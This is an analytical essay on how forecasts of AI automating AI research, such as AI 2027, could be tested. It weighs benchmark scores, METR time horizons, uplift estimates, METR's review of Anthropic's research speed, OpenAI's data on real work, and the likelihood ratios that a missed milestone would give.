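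Narayanan and Kapoor divide definitions of AGI into three kinds. The first concerns AI's effect on the world, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". But that effect depends on what people allow AI to do. No AI can do all of a medical researcher's job if we don't let it run large experiments on patients. Nobody could test in a laboratory whether a system meets such a definition, and finding out might take decades of adoption. The second kind concerns what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands the world, which nobody knows how to observe. The third kind, which includes most definitions, uses test scores, and companies can raise those without making AI much more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to recognize AGI only in retrospect.

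The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI 2027's first milestones don't depend on adoption. Because of the feedback loop between AI and AI research that Lifland described on AXRP, an automated coder could have a large effect within one company before any hospital or bank had used it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in AI Snake Oil, where they call for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They add that AGI could arrive without recursive self-improvement, or recursive self-improvement without AGI. If so, it is more useful to track the speed of research than whether a system counts as AGI, and the AI Futures Project already tries to track that speed by looking at uplift.

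This answers the point about immediate effects but makes the milestone no easier to see, because uplift rises gradually and nothing visible happens when it passes the level that Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder.

An error in measuring the gain from AI matters less when AI is improving quickly. In Kokotajlo's August estimates, the gain doubles every five months, so an observer who misjudged it by a factor of two would misdate the milestone by only five months. Observers might disagree about whether it arrived in November 2027 or April 2028, but that would hardly matter to a dispute between 2027 and 2035. If the gain doubled only every two years, the same mistake would move the date by two years. The milestones would therefore be harder to date in the slower world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

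Microsoft and OpenAI had a practical reason to want a clear definition of AGI. Their agreement let OpenAI's board declare that AGI had arrived and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Why there is no AGI*, a personal newsletter by natlikethat, reports that the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. Neither company can dispute whether that date has arrived, though it doesn't measure what AI can do.

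### One model, two scores

In the same week as OpenAI's claim about its research intern, people were arguing over whether AGI had arrived. The argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. Humans can solve all of the games. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

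The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses the same standard harness for every company's model and lets the model keep any notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score with the standard harness.

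OpenAI had been complaining about the standard harness since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's own settings, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. The higher score seems more relevant to whether AI can take over research, because a company automating its laboratory would use every memory feature it had. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on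 that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

According to TNW, OpenAI declared "the AGI era" based on the higher score. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it released the test, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

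ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to solve a game, but with OpenAI's features Astra needed fewer than the typical human player on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt calling the model "a meaningful step change". The then-current version of a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, however, put Astra level with the model it replaced.

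Someone who thinks AGI arrived in September 2026 can therefore cite a nearly perfect score and better-than-human efficiency, while a skeptic can cite the 62.7% figure, the narrow scope of the games and the flat result elsewhere. Both can do so using accurate numbers. A claim about a secret model would be harder to judge, since this model was public and its scores were published.

### Bets and forecasting questions

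One way to avoid such arguments is to agree on a test in advance. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage named ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Four are tasks they expect ordinary adults to manage: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing a short biography without inventing facts, and learning a new video game within hours. Two need professional skill, namely writing a persuasive legal brief with no made-up cases and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, making a Nobel-caliber discovery, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

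If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. But both men promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity, which makes the odds weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence.

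Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, which is harder than the list suggests because three of them call for work worthy of a major prize. An AI that did the other seven perfectly would still need one of those three. A company could automate its coding in 2027, and Brundage could still lose because the judges decided the AI's novels weren't good enough. The bet would then have a clear winner but provide little evidence for or against AI 2027.

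Marcus and Brundage must both accept the judges, who have broad discretion and can take months to decide. The judges are supposed to ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which might mean $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. That standard is sensible because few companies have a reason to build an AI that explains film plots. But the judges may then have to rule on what AI could have done, the same difficulty as with the automated coder. Marcus and Brundage have already had to clarify two tasks. They specified the length and quality of the biographies. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they also limited which proofs count and proposed a test of 20 papers.

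The judges have not yet had to rule on any task. At the end of 2025 Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could do fewer than four of the ten, so Marcus was right in predicting that no single system would do more than four by then. AI has improved a lot since, and the title of a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, suggests that the coding task is closer (SWE is software engineering). But that task requires bug-free code for a customer who can't program, which is not easy to verify. In January 2025 the forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave AI a 99% chance of being able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, so they doubted that AI would do eight tasks by the deadline more than they doubted its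 progress.

Metaculus also has a series of questions about AI 2027, 16 of them as of July 2026. They cover AI's abilities, international competition and government oversight, and the AI 2027 team advised on them. A related Metaculus question from June 2025, *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-bench?* (2025), shows how precise such questions can be. It covers runs of METR's RE-Bench with a time budget of 8 to 32 hours. In August 2025 its 13 forecasters had a median of 31 March 2027. Once someone publishes the score, there should be little dispute about whether the milestone has been reached, but the score would not show whether AI could replace a company's engineers.

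Questions closer to the milestone are harder to word. *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025), another Manifold market, is about coding ability by January 2027. After it opened, its creator had to explain that winning programming contests would not be enough and that the AI must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work. The creator then exempted technical work specific to AI research, the part that matters most to the scenario.

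The longest-running of these tests began in January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked Metaculus forecasters to predict an early form of AGI. An early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system that can do four things:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize.
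- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- Beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 the business academic Ethan Mollick reportedly wrote that AI had done every task except the Atari game. But the summary in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) credits the three successes to three different models, and the question requires one system to do them all. The rule about SAT exams is also a problem, because leading models have very likely seen more than ten and companies rarely publish what is in their training data.

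The question could also resolve "yes" too easily. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, argues that an existing language model could be trained on these particular tasks and would then meet the criteria without being general in any important sense. A confident, credible statement from the developer is enough to settle the question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two experts of his choice vote on it.

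Forecasters' dates for this question have moved back and forth. The median was October 2027 in October 2025, August 2028 in July 2026, and 3 September 2027 on 26 October 2026. On that last date, Metaculus put the middle half of the forecast between 23 September 2026 and November 2029. Taken literally, this gave about a 25% chance that a qualifying system had been announced more than a month earlier, although the question was still open. Old forecasts that nobody had revised may explain some of that 25%. Forecasters also have to guess whether anyone will run an AI on an old Atari game under the right conditions, which has little to do with how capable AI is.

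In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja attaches probabilities to specific predictions so that people can disagree with them clearly. This makes a forecaster easier to hold to account, but the predictions that are easiest to judge may not be the ones that matter most. Anyone can check a score on RE-Bench or count the rooms in a video game, yet AI could pass both tests and still be unable to run a laboratory. Whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI is much closer to what people want to know, but nobody can look up the answer.

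A few important criteria are fairly easy to judge, such as economic growth and the share of adults who work, but they would change late. In a prediction that Taylor collected, Matthew Barnett did not expect US growth to exceed 15% in any year through 2029, or labor force participation to fall by more than half by then. Yet he expected AI 2027 to "look ~correct based on vibes" until about 2029.

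## Whether present measurements show how near the milestones are

Economic growth and employment would probably change only after AI had taken over AI research. For earlier evidence, forecasters measure the length of tasks AI can do, how much time AI saves people, and how quickly a company's models improve. Such a measurement can test the forecast early only if its early values would differ between a world where AI automates coding in 2027 and one where this happens in 2035. Forecasters also need to know what value it will have when the milestone arrives.

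### Time horizon

METR started its time-horizon series because ordinary benchmarks can't track AI progress for long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI masters each new test so quickly that researchers have to replace it with a harder one, and the scores on the two tests aren't comparable. METR put tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, the time they take a skilled person. Its first collection ranged from 66 small software steps that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts get eight hours. METR runs a model on all the tasks, fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and reads the horizon off that curve.

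The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both of METR's original figures for the model, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. METR fits a type of curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. Task length doubles 3.4 times between 27 and 289 minutes, while the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. On this curve, the model would succeed at about a third of 16-hour tasks and fail a few one-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so whether AI had improved depended on which figure people used.

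METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found faster growth. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, equivalent to about 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, estimated the new pace at 10-fold a year. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets, because companies can't keep multiplying a share that is already large.

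METR then ran short of long tasks. In the spring of 2026 it estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the collection take people at least 16 hours. One more success on those five tasks raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would take eight months to grow from the bottom of that confidence interval to the top.

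Even a better measurement wouldn't give a date, because forecasters would still have to guess which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists this among the method's "huge weaknesses". In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by almost five months at the faster growth rate and by eleven months at the original one.

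### Uplift

The AI Futures Project now prefers coding uplift as a measure, partly because it has a better idea of the level an automated coder would reach. Kokotajlo extrapolated the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) and estimated that the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028, assuming that this level is 20. The project's full model puts the level at 32, which would delay the date by only three and a half months.

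Today's uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. The table uses Kokotajlo's level of 20 and his doubling time of five months, and varies only the starting uplift.

| Uplift assumed for August 2026 | Basis | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR trial | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
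| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's staff. Their average estimate of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. They think staff probably overestimate uplift, but overestimating the gain by the same factor in both surveys wouldn't change the doubling time. If staff exaggerated more in the later survey, though, the gain grew more slowly than their answers suggest. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

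METR ran an experiment to measure uplift between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as a 20% slowdown. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust staff surveys, though the AI tools they used are now far out of date.

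In August 2025 METR began a second trial with more developers and newer tools. The trial found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but Becker and colleagues consider the data unreliable and think the result is probably too low. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and the other half only 1.1 times as fast. If most of the first group stay away, a trial will find an uplift close to 1.1. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

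A randomized trial would normally be the best evidence, but this one became harder to run as the tools became more useful. Few engineers at a company close to automating its coding would be willing to go back to working without AI for a few weeks, so forecasters will probably still depend on surveys when they most need better evidence.

Surveys are easy to run, and METR (2026) calls them "flawed but useful" after running one, but says that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced. These can differ a lot. An engineer who writes five times as many small tools because they have become easier to make does not produce five times as much value.

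Unreliable surveys can also make AI look less advanced than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to help argue that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey did little to support it, because the sample was too small and the framing and answer options were poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

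### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI makes a company's researchers much more productive, the company's models should improve faster, and benchmark scores can show this without relying on people's estimates of their own productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took this approach. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

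METR considered its estimate of a doubled pace very uncertain. The estimate compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks, those with clear goals and easily checked answers. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

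That interval assumes METR chose the right way to analyze the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Anthropic may also have been behind and caught up, which would make its trend steeper than that of the industry's best models. AI 2027 is about the leading company, so 1.4 may be at least as relevant as 1.9 for testing the scenario.

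The data also leave some doubt about whether progress sped up or jumped once. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. METR also had scores for unreleased models, and these rule out a jump alone. But a forum user who redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. If part of the gain came from a single jump, forecasters shouldn't project that part forward as continuing acceleration.

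METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it applies only to October 2026, and other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In an analysis reported by Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Companies also spend on experiments, data and staff, so METR could be right about training compute and still overestimate AI's contribution. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

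The staff polls gave a much higher number, with employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rating themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In interviews, staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

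### From company speed back to uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks that a tenfold uplift is plausible all the same. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling of overall progress and works backwards:

- Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times, after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share.
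- Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, so labor has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the uplift needed just to sustain it might be about 10.

This would put Anthropic surprisingly close to an automated coder. An uplift of 10 is a gain of 9, about one doubling short of the gain of 19 in Kokotajlo's method. Cotra's figure is for research labor as a whole, and coding uplift should be higher still. But in August Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, a gain of 1. To reach 9 by the end of October, the gain would have had to double more than once a month. It is much more likely that at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

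The result of Cotra's method depends heavily on the starting estimate of how fast overall progress is. Suppose better methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as normal, methods must be improving about 1.5 times as fast, and squaring gives a labor uplift of 2 to 3. If overall progress is 3 times as fast, the uplift is 16 to 25. Both speeds are within METR's plausible range, so the report is compatible with both Kokotajlo's modest August figure and a company that has nearly automated its coding. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 also adds little evidence, given how METR rated the polls.

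### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they mostly have to trust METR on what caused the speed-up and whether it will continue.

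In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster, and that the details were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

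Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to exaggerate its speed. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR found the company's August public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. This suggests Anthropic was understating its speed a few months before the share sale, which makes exaggeration a less likely explanation.

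METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This would matter to forecasters with short timelines, but METR was not confident in it, having changed its mind several times during the investigation about what the obstacles might be. Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

Even with full access, evaluators can have trouble telling whether a company has passed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the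 models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much depends on the baseline, because METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case twice that rate would still be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

The strongest evidence against an early date comes from OpenAI. In September it published its agents' success rates on real research work by task length and month, and in mid-November it extended the series and revised its method. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam calculates from these figures that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. His estimate is higher than OpenAI's own because he allowed for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Google's data, which cover a single period, give about nine minutes.

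Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same standard, the horizons in the original AI 2027 trajectory are more than 100 times too long.

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take about 15 months at the rate METR has measured since 2024. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than the roughly 2.6-fold increase expected at METR's rate. If he is right about the growth, the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, and a forecast based on benchmarks will put the milestones more than 15 months too early.

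Part of the gap comes from whose time the researchers count. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Naam replies that the gap is much larger than tenfold. It is, but a factor of ten would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. Naam also acknowledges that AI 2027 recognized that benchmark lengths might not carry over to real work. Kokotajlo requires a one-year horizon on METR's scale, which leaves plenty of room for AI to do worse in practice.

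The slow growth is harder for them to explain, although it may have other causes. OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down. The company also restricted work on Astra in August, so staff may have relied more on weaker models for part of the period. Neither explanation is established. Errors by the AI classifier behind OpenAI's September data could also hide real improvement or make it appear when there was none.

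AI can save a lot of time even when it is unreliable, so OpenAI's figures also contradict METR's finding at Anthropic less directly than they seem to. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of the tasks that take a researcher three hours, and she spends ten minutes checking each result and does the failed tasks herself. On average, a task now takes her 10 + 90 = 100 minutes instead of 180, so she works 1.8 times as fast, even though the agent's success rate on tasks of that length is far below 80%.

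The two sets of evidence therefore bear on different parts of the forecast. The automated coder has to outdo the engineers on its own, and an AI that is dependable only on 15-minute tasks probably couldn't. OpenAI's data are better evidence of whether AI can work alone than Anthropic's overall speed, which comes from people and AI working together. But AI 2027 also predicted that AI would speed up research well before it could replace anyone, and METR's report is the better test of that. Naam wants Anthropic to publish task-level data like OpenAI's, which would let outsiders compare the two companies on the same measure.

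### Whether the two sides expect different scores

If people with short and long timelines expected very different benchmark results, a year or two of scores would show who was right. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people at the start of 2025 to forecast several measures for the end of that year. The table gives some results from Epoch AI's review.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
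|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI split the forecasters by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who said 2030 or earlier tended to predict higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the benchmarks related to AI research. The group with later dates did slightly better, with an average accuracy score of 0.059 against −0.014, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

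Much of the disagreement is about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Two people can accept the same RE-Bench score and still disagree about what it means, because the benchmark's tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once.

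The survey is a weak test of committed skeptics, because few of them took part. Half the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so most of the "long timelines" group would count as optimists elsewhere. But even these people underestimated revenue by almost half. That seems to favor the short-timelines side, since companies presumably pay for AI because it is useful. However, revenue can also grow quickly if AI is a very good assistant without replacing anyone, and both groups of forecasters could accept that explanation.

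### Which measurements would separate the views

The most useful measurements are those on which the two sides expect different results and which someone can take before the end of 2027.

| Measurement | If coding is automated in 2027 | If it is a decade away | Usefulness in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | High | Probably also high | Low, since both views allow it |
| Time horizon on benchmarks | Months or years | Could still reach weeks | Low unless METR builds much longer tasks |
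| Staff estimates of uplift | Very high | Could also be high | Low, since staff judge their own speed badly |
| Revenue | Grows very fast | Could also grow fast | Moderate |
| Success on real work without help | Rises to days or weeks of work | Stays at minutes or hours | High if companies publish it in a consistent form |
| Speed at which a company's models improve | Keeps increasing | Settles at a new, steady rate | High if evaluators see unreleased models |

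The last of these depends largely on the size of the change. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index is now rising by 29 points a year, up from an implied rate of about 15 before October 2025. If there was instead a jump followed by milder acceleration, the current rate would be about 25. After six months, the index would differ by only two points between the two accounts. METR's chart already shows gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same one, so we won't be able to tell from a few more releases which account is right.

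Compounding acceleration would be much easier to see. If AI's help doubled Anthropic's pace again, to about 58 points a year, the index would rise by 14 or 15 points in three months instead of 7. An evaluator with access to the unreleased models could detect that well before the end of 2027. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed within weeks, but another measurement so soon after METR's can't show whether the pace is still rising. Anthropic would have to report the same measure again several months later to show that.

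## How much a missed date should change a forecast

While people wait for better measurements, they can also test forecasts by checking whether milestones arrive on time. Suppose 2027 ends and no company has a superhuman AI researcher, even though nobody has deliberately slowed AI development. This would not refute a forecaster who gave the milestone a 60% chance, because she also gave a 40% chance to a miss. But it would be evidence against her forecast if other forecasters had thought a miss more likely than she did, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

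### What one miss is worth

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an outcome is on one view than on another. For example, a reader might start out thinking that two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, are equally likely to be right about AI. Ann gives the milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Ben gives it 2%. The chance of a miss is therefore 75% on Ann's view and 98% on Ben's, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.75, or about 1.3 to 1 in Ben's favor. After a miss, the reader's confidence in Ann should fall from 50% to 43%.

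In a second example, Ann says 60% and Ben says 5%. A miss favors Ben by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1, and confidence in Ann should fall to 30%. If the milestone arrives, that favors Ann by 0.60/0.05, or 12 to 1, and confidence in her should rise to 92%.

The table also includes two real disagreements. The first is over Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's analysis, Greenblatt took this to mean a chance of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%. The second, in the last row, is over a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which Lifland and colleagues called "likely" and Mowshowitz gave a little less than an even chance. The table assumes that these mean 60% and 45%.

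| Forecasts compared | A miss favors the lower forecast by | Confidence in the higher forecast after a miss | Arrival favors the higher forecast by | Confidence in the higher forecast after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 25%, Ben 2% | 1.3 to 1 | 43% | 12.5 to 1 | 93% |
| Ann 60%, Ben 5% | 2.4 to 1 | 30% | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Anthropic 50%, Greenblatt 6% | 1.9 to 1 | 35% | 8.3 to 1 | 89% |
| Lifland and colleagues 60%, Mowshowitz 45% | 1.4 to 1 | 42% | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |

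In the first three rows, we would learn far more from a milestone arriving than from a miss, because one side thought arrival very unlikely while both sides thought a miss quite possible. In the last row, we would learn little from either result, because the two forecasts are so close.

A forecaster's own confidence also limits how much a miss can count against her. If she gave a milestone a 60% chance, she gave a miss 40%. Even compared with someone who had ruled the milestone out completely, a miss would count against her by only 1/0.40, or 2.5 to 1. Alexander described AI 2027 as an 80th percentile fast scenario, which implies about a 20% chance of events moving that quickly, so a miss could count against that view by at most 1.25 to 1. The forecasts of November 2026 are firmer and so easier to test. If "likely" means above 50%, the limit for them is more than 2 to 1.

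Vague wording weakens a test. Greenblatt had to guess Anthropic's probability because the company wrote "we expect" in one document, which suggests more than 50%, and "could emerge" in another, which suggests closer to 25%. If Anthropic meant about 25%, a miss favors Greenblatt's forecast over Anthropic's by only 1.25 to 1. He would count the prediction as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. He thinks one missed 50% forecast should not change anyone's mind much, but he wants the people who made it to admit that it failed.

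Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, gave a more alarming forecast. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. If he means 10%, six months without either event would favor a forecast of no risk over his by only about 1.1 to 1. People could take a 10% warning seriously and still learn almost nothing if neither event happened.

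Missing a milestone can be more informative when an earlier one has been met. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report on Anthropic bears only on whether AI can automate AI research. Many people with long timelines doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything, because they think it needs data from outside the laboratory. Suppose Ann gives the AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and the broader AI a 50% chance. If the AI researcher arrives early in the year, her probability of the broader AI by December should rise to about 50/60, or 83%. Someone who doubts the step might say 10%. If the broader AI then fails to appear, the result favors the doubter by 0.90/0.17, or more than 5 to 1. Missing both milestones could count against Ann's 60% forecast by at most 1/0.40, or 2.5 to 1.

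### What a miss does to one forecaster's dates

A missed date also changes a forecast when there is no rival forecast to compare it with. Suppose someone gives the milestone a 60% chance in 2027, a 20% chance in 2028–2030, and a 20% chance of coming later or never. If 2027 passes without it, she has to drop the 60% and scale the remaining 40% up to 100%, which gives 50% to 2028–2030 and 50% to later or never. Her median moves from 2027 to the end of 2030, although she hasn't changed her mind about how AI works.

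How far the median moves after a missed date depends on the shape of the whole distribution. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in August, Kokotajlo gave an automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same chances were January 2030 and October 2070. If a forecaster's 50% date passes without an automated coder, half of the original probability is left, and four-fifths of that half lies before the 90% date. Kokotajlo would then have to give the milestone an 80% chance of arriving within two and a half years, and Lifland would have to give it an 80% chance within about 41 years. Kokotajlo should therefore still expect the automated coder soon after missing his median, while Lifland could reasonably think it was decades away.

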